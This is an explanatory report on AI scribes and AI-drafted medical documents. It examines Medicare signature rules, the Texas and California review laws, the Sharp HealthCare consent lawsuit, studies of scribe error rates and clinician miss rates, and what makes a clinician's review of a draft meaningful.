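CMS added AI to its signature fact sheet in July 2025 and announced the revision in its *MLN Connects Newsletter for September 4, 2025* (2025). According to a summary by LeadingAge (2025), an association of non-profit organizations that care for older people, a physician or other practitioner must sign a medical record to authenticate it when another party transcribes it, whether that is a person, AI or dictation software.

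"Transcribed" suits dictation software because the clinician chose the words. An ambient scribe selects and rephrases what was said, as the one in Dubai did when it turned a conversation about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations". A language model that writes a letter of medical necessity may have no speech to transcribe. LeadingAge mentions no duty to tell Medicare that AI wrote the text. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a university compliance page on AI scribes, calls them essentially "invisible to the payers", which care mainly that the note reflects what happened at the visit.

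### Late signatures and corrections

A clinician who forgets to sign a note can't add the signature weeks later, because CMS allows only the short delay that transcription normally takes. CMS also never accepts retroactive orders. Contractors interpret the allowed delay differently. RACmonitor's *To Sign or Not to Sign* quotes one that expects a signature within "a couple of days" and another that usually expects it at the time of the service.

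A clinician can send an attestation if a signature is missing from anything except an order. Only the person who made the entry can sign the attestation, even if a colleague in the same practice knows the case. A contractor that requests an attestation gives the clinic 20 days to supply it. The clinician can write it long after the visit, but can't use it to backdate a document that a rule required before treatment began.

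CMS offers optional wording for clinicians who need to attest to a note they forgot to sign. The clinician attests that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge" and acknowledges that falsifying or omitting a material fact can bring legal liability. A clinician who forgot to sign may therefore vouch for the note's truth more explicitly than one who signed on time. The attestation carries less weight if the signer has not read the note, because it is limited to "the best of my knowledge."

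The suggested wording doesn't fit AI drafts well. The clinician attests that the entry reflects "signatures/notations that I made" while treating the patient, but an AI scribe may have written every sentence.

A clinician who corrects a note should mark the change as a correction and give its date and author. *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, from the Medicare contractor Noridian, requires the original text to remain identifiable. CMS tells reviewers not to deny a claim just because a practice has fallen short of these record-keeping principles. But CGS Administrators (2025), another contractor, had noticed more late signatures and badly made corrections, and it told practices not to amend a record once a contractor has requested it.

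Joan's rheumatologist added the vomiting to the record only after the payer had refused the drug. The addition was true, but it was weaker evidence than the same sentence in the original note would have been, because a sceptical reviewer could wonder whether the denial had prompted it.

### Why "signed but not read" fails

Some record systems can apply a clinician's signature automatically. Palmetto GBA's *Medicare Medical Records* warns that some of them "do not mandate or permit" the clinician to review an entry first. Such a system might sign a dictated note before anyone has typed it, or treat a note as approved if the physician does not object within a week.

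Under CMS's interpretation of the hospital rules in its guidance for inspectors, a practitioner can't authenticate an entry that hasn't been transcribed yet or can't be displayed on screen. CMS's *A 0454*, which covers the same rules, adds that failing to disapprove an entry within a set period does not count as authentication. The hospital needs a way to establish that the practitioner authenticated the entry after it was created.

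Contractors also reject notes marked "signed but not read". Palmetto GBA's *Signature Requirements* (2013) shows that this policy is much older than AI scribes. The mark is honest and might help a later clinician. But payers ask for a signature partly so that the clinician asserts they reviewed the record, and the mark contradicts that assertion.

The policy penalizes physicians more reliably for admitting they didn't read a note than for not reading it. If a physician signs an unread note and writes "not read" beside the signature, the record is unacceptable, but it looks fine without those two words. Palmetto GBA accepts "closed by", "released by" and "signature derived from controlled access password", none of which refers to reading.

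The signature section of CMS's manual expressly equates signing with reviewing only for rubber stamps, which CMS allows when a disability prevents a clinician from signing by hand. A clinician who uses a stamp certifies that they have reviewed the document. For electronic records, Palmetto GBA similarly advises practices to choose a system with a process for verifying that the signer has reviewed the entry and found that it contains what they intended. A practice can have valid signatures without following this advice.

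If Medicare's rules applied to Joan, the documents on her side of the case would carry these assertions:

| Document | Identity | Reading | Truth | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Yes | Contractors expect it | The note adequately documents the care | Yes, according to contractors |
| Billing codes and claim | No separate signature on the codes | Not mentioned | Yes, for the codes | Through the signature on the note |
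| Prior authorization request | Yes, if a rule demands it or the source is in doubt | Contractors expect it for the attached records | Yes, for the attached records | Yes, because the clinic is asking for cover |
| Letter of medical necessity or appeal | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, in the text | Yes, in the text |
| Attestation for a missing signature | Yes, from the author only | Not mentioned | Yes, to the best of the signer's knowledge | Not mentioned |

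Medicare's signature rules do not specifically address letters and appeals, so the entries for those are based on what the documents argue. The coverage determination is omitted because the payer signs it. Medical need comes up often because most of these documents are written to get care paid for. Reading the document before signing is mostly an expectation rather than a stated requirement.

### Texas and California require review by law

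Texas is one of two states that have written human review of AI text into statute. *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, covers practitioners who use AI "for diagnostic purposes", which include getting recommendations on a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record. Practitioners must tell patients about the AI and review all records created with it, following standards set by the Texas Medical Board. Civil penalties reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. After three violations, a regulator can suspend or revoke a practitioner's licence.

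The bill as introduced in the Texas Legislature went further, covering AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and requiring practitioners to review the information to ensure its accuracy. A House analysis describes another early version, which required the review to ensure that the data was accurate and properly managed. The final Act dropped these phrases. It requires a review but leaves the medical board's standards to determine what the reviewer must achieve.

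The narrower scope also matters for AI scribes. *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access* (Pierce, 2025), the Texas Medical Association's account of the law, likewise ties the review duty to diagnostic uses. A scribe that proposes a diagnosis probably falls under the Act. One that only records what the rheumatologist said about Joan's joints may not, although a mistake in its note could affect her treatment just as much.

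California ties review to disclosure instead. Its law AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review. When a clinic uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information, the message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must come at the start and end of a phone call and stay on screen throughout a video. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed these requirements as existing law in August 2026.

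*Section 1339.75* of the California Health and Safety Code waives the disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption while considering the bill, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024) notes that the law does not cover messages about appointments and bills, and that the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break it.

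Suppose Joan lives in California and writes to ask whether she can drink alcohol while taking methotrexate, and software drafts a reply. The reply can go out without a disclaimer if the rheumatologist reads it first, but if nobody reads it, Joan must be told that AI wrote it. The exemption depends on the reading and does not mention a signature.

This gives clinics a reason to read their messages, and it warns patients when no professional has checked the answer. But Joan can't verify that the clinic followed the law, because a reply would arrive without a disclaimer whether the rheumatologist wrote it, the rheumatologist read it, or the clinic unlawfully sent it unread. The law also allows any licensed or certified provider to do the reading, so a clinic could give the whole day's drafts to one busy nurse.

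Neither law requires the reviewer to guarantee that the text is true. A Texas physician can review a record as the board's standards require and still miss an error, and a California nurse can read a message carefully and still approve a wrong answer.

### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

A lawsuit in San Diego concerns an allegedly false statement that a clinician could have caught without medical knowledge. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that the health system began using the ambient scribe Abridge in April 2025. According to the complaint, Sharp recorded patients without telling them, and their notes falsely stated that they had consented.

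The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, learned of the recording when he read the notes from his visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He sued in the county's Superior Court in late November 2025 and wants to represent other patients. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. Saucedo seeks damages, a correction to his records and a proper consent process. The suit cites a state law that allows $5,000 per violation, ArcaMax reports.

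Sharp told reporters that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities and that it was "unable to comment on pending litigation". News coverage mentions no formal answer from Sharp and no ruling, so the allegations remain unproven. According to TechTarget (2026), patients brought a similar federal suit against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, on 8 April 2026. They allege that these systems also used Abridge without consent.

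If Saucedo's account is right, his note contains a false statement about what happened in front of the clinician. A signature on the note could still correctly identify the clinician, and Saucedo could still have needed the visit. A contractor checking for a legible, dated signature would find no problem. Anyone who had been in the room could have corrected the statement by reading it and remembering whether somebody had asked.

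The signature also wouldn't show how the sentence got into the note. HealthExec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* describes the accusation that patients were marked down as having consented instead of being asked. A clinician might have knowingly lied, or might have signed without noticing a sentence that a template supplied, and the signed notes could be identical in both cases.

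A better template would at least make the clinician choose the consent wording. The University of Calgary (2026) in Canada offers separate wording for patients who decline an AI scribe and for those who withdraw consent partway through a visit. If no wording appears until someone selects a version, a false statement of consent can enter the note only if that person selects the wrong one, deliberately or carelessly.

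### Proving that someone read the text

The same University of Calgary template includes the sentence "The clinician reviewed and edited the final note for accuracy and completeness." Stanford's AI notes also include an attestation that the clinician reviewed the text. These sentences are more explicit than a bare signature, but software can insert them before the clinician has opened the draft, so a clinician who signs without reading the note will also sign the attestation without reading it.

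A payer can see from the document whether it was signed, but needs other evidence, such as the record system's log, to find out whether anyone read it. UTHealth Houston lists data showing rapid sign-off among the things an audit could expose. If a clinician signs a four-page note three seconds after opening it, the log is strong evidence that the clinician did not read it. Two minutes on the screen is much weaker evidence that the clinician did read it, because the clinician may have been on the phone.

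Joan's rheumatologist would do well in such an audit even though the signed document omits the vomiting, because the log would show that the rheumatologist opened the draft, corrected the spelling of a drug and then signed.

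## How often AI drafts are wrong and how often reviewers notice

How often clinicians sign a flawed draft, as Joan's rheumatologist did, depends on how many drafts contain an error and how many of those errors the signer catches. Researchers have often counted errors in drafts, finding them in anywhere from one note in twenty to nearly every note. They have seldom measured how many errors signers catch, and the best-known experiment that did used replies to patients' messages, not visit notes.

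### Four kinds of error

Fox, Markham and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes in August 2026 and found clear examples of four kinds of error (*One note in three*, 2026).

An invented statement has no support in the consultation or the record. During one telephone consultation, for example, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The scribe's note still had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

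An omission is information that belongs in the note but is missing from it. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the advice based on this diagnosis but left out the diagnosis itself.

A wrong detail changes a fact that someone stated. A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, but the note gave the dose as 500 mg up to four times a day, half the maximum the clinician had stated.

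A scribe can also record a withdrawn remark as fact. One clinician proposed a thumb spica (a thumb splint), then immediately said "not a thumb spica" and chose a wrist brace. The note recorded that the clinician had applied the spica. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the published classifications, because the scribe had neither invented nor misheard the splint. They found it in only one consultation, so nobody knows how common it is. In a similar mistake, notes from all three products recorded plans as already carried out. One note recorded an electrocardiogram (a heart tracing) as performed at the clinic when the patient still had to book it.

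A clinician can catch a wrong paracetamol dose by reading the line that contains it, but can catch an omission only by remembering what is missing from the draft.

### The August 2026 audit

Fox and colleagues gave the three scribes the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Two scribes were given audio, while the third was given transcripts and wrote two versions of each note. The scribes produced 565 notes, most in August 2026 and the rest in June.

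The team also used AI to look for the errors. Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, searched every note 12 times, with most searches targeting one kind of error. It proposed 13,678 candidates and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately compared each of these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate they could reasonably defend rejecting. When the two models disagreed, another OpenAI model decided. This left 618 candidates, about one in ten of the 5,898.

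At least one error remained in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The 618 findings include repeats, because several searches could turn up the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A clinician who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The next largest group was invented names and sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

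A scribe connected to a hospital's records would usually have the patient's name and the visit date, but none of the three products did. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of flawed notes falls to 24.8%. That is probably a fairer estimate for a connected scribe, although excluding every date error may be too generous.

The error rates for individual products were 21%, 40% and 42%. Fox and colleagues advise against ranking them, partly because the product with the lowest rate worked from transcripts and so could not mishear anything. That product also wrote half the notes, which lowered the average. The consultations the team scripted did not inflate the overall result. Scribes made errors in 43% of notes on the recorded British consultations, compared with 18% on the scripts the team had designed to cause errors.

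### How the rate depends on the reviewer

Fox, a physician, checked 21 of the surviving errors mixed with nine rejected candidates, without knowing which were which. He agreed with 20 of the 21. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 surviving errors in another sample. However, they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors. These checks can't show whether the AI reviewers threw out many real mistakes or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected mistake.

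The team then measured how much the reviewer's instructions mattered. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors, under a more lenient instruction. It was told to keep any candidate error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
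|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were the same in every row. Changing the reviewing model doubled the share of notes flagged as flawed, and changing the instruction more than tripled it. Under the lenient instruction, almost every draft was flagged as containing something worth correcting.

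Human reviewers don't offer a firm standard either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether suspected documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 31% figure is therefore best read as the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute. It excludes errors that the AI searches missed, and a careful clinician would probably want to change many more notes.

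All four researchers worked at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. Composo benefits if hospitals believe that scribes make errors and that error rates mean little without a documented method. The researchers used none of Composo's products to produce the results, and they published their instructions, code and all 618 findings. They did not name the three scribes or publish the scribes' notes, so outsiders can apply the method to other notes but can't check the figures for these products.

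### Earlier tests

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe with real patients in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of their own drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe had misattributed or included by accident in 9.3%. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the physician's plan.

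About two thirds of the drafts had no problems, and 5.3% had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, which may have made them more forgiving. They also rated the drafts from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, so they could not report an omission if they had also forgotten the missing detail.

In Ontario, the government agency Supply Ontario tested scribes before recommending them to doctors. It sent vendors the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes that came back. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, gives the results for the 20 products that won approval:

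- Nine invented information or added to the treatment plan. Some notes said "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

Every approved product made at least one kind of error. Actual performance may have been worse, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have run a recording several times before choosing a result, though they had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes. Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points in the competition, compared with 159 for a business presence in Ontario, and a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

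The tests are older than the report, so some of these products have probably improved since they were tested. The Auditor General dates the list of approved vendors to April 2025, while Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) says that Ontario recommended the scribes in 2024.

The American Veterans Health Administration compared notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 people for five standardized primary care cases, according to HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026). The study appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 17 April 2026. Raters scored the notes for accuracy, thoroughness, organization and other qualities without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher in every category. The Hospitalist reports that the gap was especially large in a case of back pain, where the human notes averaged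 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

Conditions were difficult for the scribes. Speakers had accents in two of the five recordings, according to NEJM Clinician. One recording also had background noise, and one was of a visit where both people wore masks. The human note-takers also worked from recordings, so they did not have to treat the patient while taking notes. Quality scores can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes, on an earlier version of the scale, correlated at only 0.07.

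| Study | When scribes wrote the notes | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | July and August 2024 | The physicians who saw the patients | 32% of notes had a problem, 5.3% a serious one |
| Auditor General of Ontario | By April 2025 | Medical professionals assessing bids | All 20 products made errors in two test notes |
| Veterans Health Administration | Before April 2026 | Blinded raters | AI notes scored below human notes in every category |
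| Fox and colleagues | June and August 2026 | AI models, with samples checked by two clinicians | 31.3% of notes had an error, or 24.8% without identities and dates |

### Why the rates differ

Some of the differences come from what the researchers counted. Ontario's figure of 60% for wrong drugs is the share of products that made the mistake at least once, not the share of notes that contained it. Other studies count sentences. In one that Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from AI notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. This sounds much better than an error in 31% of notes. But suppose that a note has 25 sentences, each with a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, independently of the others. The chance of at least one invention in the note is

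1 − (1 − 0.0147)^25 ≈ 0.31

or about 31%. The exact match is a coincidence, because Fox and colleagues counted other kinds of error as well, but a vendor could truthfully advertise a scribe as more than 98% accurate while almost a third of its notes contained an invention.

The similar results from Davis and the August audit are also partly a coincidence. Physicians rating their own drafts from memory would miss some errors that a comparison with the transcript would reveal, while the audit rejected errors that a physician might have counted. Nobody has run the same test on both the 2024 and 2026 scribes, so the similar results do not show that scribes stopped improving between those years.

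Some consultations are also harder to record than others. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed British general practitioners in August 2025. The 141 respondents who used scribes reported extra errors most often when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's main language was not English (31%). A test with one healthy patient speaking clearly would underestimate the error rate in many real clinics.

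### What reviewers catch

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) describes a test of how well physicians check AI drafts. The researchers asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review AI replies to 18 fictitious patient messages and edit them before "sending" them. Four of the 18 drafts contained a significant error.

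Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Only five of the 20 physicians caught this error.

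In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each flawed draft without changing a word. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

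At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but no more than 45% left the draft unedited. So at least 20% edited each flawed draft and still sent the error, much as Joan's rheumatologist corrected a spelling and then signed.

The experiment was small, and the physicians knew that no real patient would receive their replies. They had also never met these patients, whereas a clinician reviewing a visit note was at the visit. Clinicians may be more selective in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. The two-thirds figure is a reason for caution about review in general, but the figure for visit notes could be higher or lower.

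A scribe vendor's August 2026 preprint, which Fox and colleagues cite, provides better evidence on notes. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. If all the automated flags were correct, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the flawed notes, even though their task was to find errors. Some of the flags may have been false alarms, and all the authors worked for the vendor, so the preprint only weakly supports a miss rate like the one in Biro's experiment.

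### How much general practitioners correct

Blease and colleagues asked 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes about their own checking. Of these, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% said they correct nearly all of it, while 16% said they correct 10% or less. Half considered the errors minor or insignificant, and 14% said the errors had significant or critical implications.

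These answers are hard to interpret because general practitioners can report only the errors they noticed. One who corrects 10% of notes might have a good scribe and simple cases, or might sign most drafts after a glance. Most respondents saw more than 20 patients a day, which left little time to check each draft. More than half rated the AI documentation better than standard notes, but early adopters often like a tool more than later users do.

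In Taylor and colleagues' data on actual edits, physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unchanged and changed 9% of the words in a typical draft. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. Specialty explains some of this variation (ear, nose and throat surgeons changed far more than family physicians), but personal habits probably matter too. About two thirds of the drafts that physicians rated had nothing wrong with them, so an unchanged draft is not proof of carelessness.

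### Why experts accept wrong suggestions

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

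When the AI suggested the right rating, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it suggested a wrong one, the least experienced group rated only 20% correctly, and the most experienced group 46%.

Clinicians make similar mistakes in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

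Some invented statements in a visit note should be easier to catch than a wrong mammogram category, because a clinician knows whether a telephone call included a physical examination, while the radiologists had to interpret an ambiguous image. However, fluent sentences may seem more trustworthy than a category on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion* raises this possibility but found no study that had tested it directly.

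More reliable scribes could make clinicians worse at catching errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts they saw were fine, and Robert Wachter has the same worry about notes. Suppose a new version of a scribe cuts the share of flawed drafts from 30% to 15%, but clinicians relax and miss five sixths of the flawed drafts instead of two thirds. The share of signed notes with an error would fall from 20% to 12.5%, a smaller improvement than the halving the vendor could report for drafts.

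### An illustration with 20 notes a day

Imagine a clinician who signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day. If 31.3% of the drafts are flawed and the clinician misses two thirds of the flawed ones, the number signed with an error still in them is

20 × 0.313 × 2/3 ≈ 4.2

or about four notes a day. This calculation joins studies of different tasks. The error rate comes from visit notes that AI models checked against transcripts, and the miss rate comes from physicians editing replies to fictitious patients. Nobody has measured both in the same clinic, so the result shows what the two rates would mean together and does not estimate what happens in practice.

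Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Share of drafts with an error | Flawed drafts among 20 | Signed with the error if reviewers miss two thirds | Signed with the error if reviewers miss one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% (serious errors, Davis) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 24.8% (August audit without identities and dates) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 31.3% (August audit) | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 96.5% (August audit, lenient review) | 19.3 | 12.9 | 6.4 |

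The top row matters most for patients. Even if one draft in twenty contains a serious error, a clinician who misses two thirds of them would sign three or four such drafts in a five-day week. Clinicians may catch serious errors more often than trivial ones, which would lower that number, but 15 of the 20 physicians in Biro's study missed the child with ketoacidosis.

### Does signing make a draft safe?

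Officials and vendors often respond to concerns about errors by pointing to the clinician who signs. After the Ontario report came out, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, told reporters that "doctors make any final decisions on prescribing medications", according to CP24 (2026). He also emphasized that the errors had occurred during testing.

A clinician's signature makes a draft safe only if the clinician reads the draft, knows enough to recognize its errors, actually notices them, and corrects them before anyone relies on the document.

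It is uncertain how often clinicians read what they sign. Guidelines told Ontario's doctors to review AI notes, but their AI scribes did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended requiring this confirmation. A doctor could still click to confirm without reading the note, as with the attestations in Calgary and at Stanford.

Clinicians usually know enough to check a visit note, because they remember whether they examined the patient and which splint they applied. That memory fades, however, and a quarter of the ratings at Davis came more than 21 hours after the visit. Reviewers of authorization letters may not have this kind of first-hand knowledge.

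The weakest assumption is that clinicians notice errors. The physicians in Biro's study missed most of them, and the radiologists followed wrong suggestions even when they had the image in front of them. Omissions are likely to be even harder to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Language models also have trouble with omissions. In tests that Fox and colleagues describe, they were good at detecting content that had been added to a note or altered, but did little better than chance when content was missing.

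Clinicians may also correct an error too late, as happened in Joan's case. A reply to a patient goes out as soon as the physician approves it, and a claim may reach the payer within days.

Signing probably does make AI drafts safer. Physicians change many of the drafts, and even in Biro's experiment they caught about a third of the flawed ones. But the evidence doesn't support assuming that a signed draft is safe. Fox and colleagues did not test how many of their 618 findings a signing clinician would have caught, though they call such a study the obvious next step. Until someone does it, nobody can say how much protection a signature provides for visit notes.

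### Human-written notes also contain errors

Defenders of AI scribes point out that clinicians have always made mistakes in their own notes. A tired physician can forget to mention vomiting, for example. If AI notes contain errors at the same rate as the notes they replace, the errors are a reason to improve documentation in general, not to avoid AI scribes.

The evidence on how often AI drafts are wrong is mixed. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and physician notes on the same encounters. According to Fox and colleagues, it found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The result depends on a single yes-or-no question, and all the authors had ties to the vendor, though a vendor has little reason to exaggerate its own product's errors. The physicians' 20% also shows that human notes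 are not a perfect standard.

Other comparisons favour AI scribes or find little difference. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* covers 18 pairs of notes. The AI versions averaged 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' versions. The AI notes were better organized and more thorough, but slightly less accurate. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* covers 710 emergency visits. AI and human scribes produced notes of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children. Physicians also added more text to the AI notes and spent longer on them.

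The Veterans Health Administration found a much larger advantage for human notes, but it compared them with AI drafts that no clinician had corrected. Patients receive care based on signed notes, so the fair comparison is between human and AI-drafted notes after signing. The August audit doesn't provide that comparison either, because it included no human notes.

Equal error rates would not make AI drafts and physician-written notes equally risky. A physician has to think of each sentence when writing a note but can let a wrong one pass when reviewing a draft. AI errors can also repeat across many patients. One product in the August audit left out the clinician's stated diagnosis in 22 consultations, a pattern the other two products never showed. Such a fault in an AI scribe affects the patients of everyone who uses it, whereas a physician who forgets to write down diagnoses affects only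 their own patients. If somebody notices the fault, the vendor can correct it for all users at once.

### How a signed error spreads

A signed note becomes a source for other documents. Clinicians often begin a note by copying text from the previous one, and a study of hospital records from 2010, which Fox and colleagues cite, found that 54% to 78% of the text in successive notes was duplicated. Clinicians had this habit long before AI scribes, and it can now copy the scribes' errors into later notes.

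Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, argue that AI mistakes may be particularly hard to stop because they may look more alike than human ones and stand out less in review. Hospitals also use notes to measure quality, predict which patients are at risk and develop further AI tools, so a repeated error could distort all of these. Togunwa and Platt do not measure how often this happens, but they cite older evidence that clinically significant errors remained in notes produced with speech recognition software even after clinicians had reviewed them.

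The errors may also affect some patients more than others. Togunwa and Platt cite research in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. If AI scribes have the same weakness and reviewers miss most errors, Black patients' records will become less accurate than white patients' with every visit.

Suppose Joan's scribe, besides leaving out the vomiting, had written that she "tolerates methotrexate well". The rheumatologist signs the note. Three months later, a nurse practitioner copies the sentence into the next note, and Joan's family physician includes it in a referral letter. Correcting the original note would not change either copy.

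When the clinic later asks the payer to keep covering adalimumab, the authorization software searches Joan's record for evidence about methotrexate. It finds the same sentence in three documents, each signed by a different clinician. None of the three had asked Joan how she was coping with methotrexate, but a payer's nurse could reasonably conclude that they all had.

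## What makes a review meaningful

Any of the three clinicians could have corrected the sentence about methotrexate by asking Joan one question. A review is meaningful only if the reviewer has enough information, time, skill and authority to find an error and change the document.

### Four things a reviewer needs

Suppose Joan's rheumatologist is away and an equally experienced colleague signs the letter of medical necessity instead. The letter doesn't mention the vomiting. The colleague wasn't at the visit, so even an hour of careful reading would not reveal the omission.

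Reviewers can also run out of time. A clinician with 20 drafts to sign in the last 15 minutes before going home has 45 seconds for each, which is enough time to skim a note but not to read it.

The reviewer also needs skill. A newly qualified nurse practitioner might have the whole record and enough time to read it, but not know that 15 mg a week is a modest dose of methotrexate that needs an explanation.

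Authority is the easiest condition to overlook. If the payer's online form offers only "failed" or "not tried" for each earlier drug, the rheumatologist can see that neither answer explains Joan's dose but has nowhere to say so. Clinic staff have a similar problem if they notice a clinical mistake in a request but aren't allowed to correct it.

A reviewer who meets all four conditions can still miss an error. The radiologists who accepted wrong AI suggestions were trained and had the mammograms in front of them. A good review process therefore also has to keep the reviewer's attention on the lines most likely to be wrong.

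### How long it takes to read 20 notes

Suppose a clinician receives 20 drafts a day, each 500 words long, and reads at 250 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult. Reading them all takes

20 × 500 ÷ 250 = 40 minutes

Checking a note against the patient's record takes longer than reading it. In *VeriFact*, a study of automatic fact-checking (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians compared 13,290 statements about hospital patients with the patients' records. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per statement for each clinician. At that pace, checking a note of 25 sentences would take an hour. However, these clinicians had never met the patients, and someone who has just seen a patient can confirm many sentences from memory.

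It would be a mistake to subtract the 40 minutes from the time that scribes save. Measured savings already include whatever review clinicians actually did. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, after any time they spent reading and correcting drafts. If a clinician already reads for r minutes, reading everything would add 40 − r minutes, which leaves a saving of

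27 − (40 − r) = r − 13 minutes

A clinician who already reads for 30 minutes a day would still save 17 minutes, while one who reads for five would lose eight. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure this existing reading time, r. The example also assumes that AI drafts every note, which was not true of everyone in that group.

Other research on whether AI scribes save time is mixed. PTAC, a committee that advises the American health secretary on new ways to pay physicians, commissioned a survey of the evidence, *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026). It cites some studies in which scribes saved time and others in which documentation time did not change significantly or even rose because clinicians had to correct the drafts.

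### Links from each sentence to its source

Software can link each sentence in a draft to the moment in the recording or the entry in the record that supports it. A clinician who doubts a dose can then check it in seconds.

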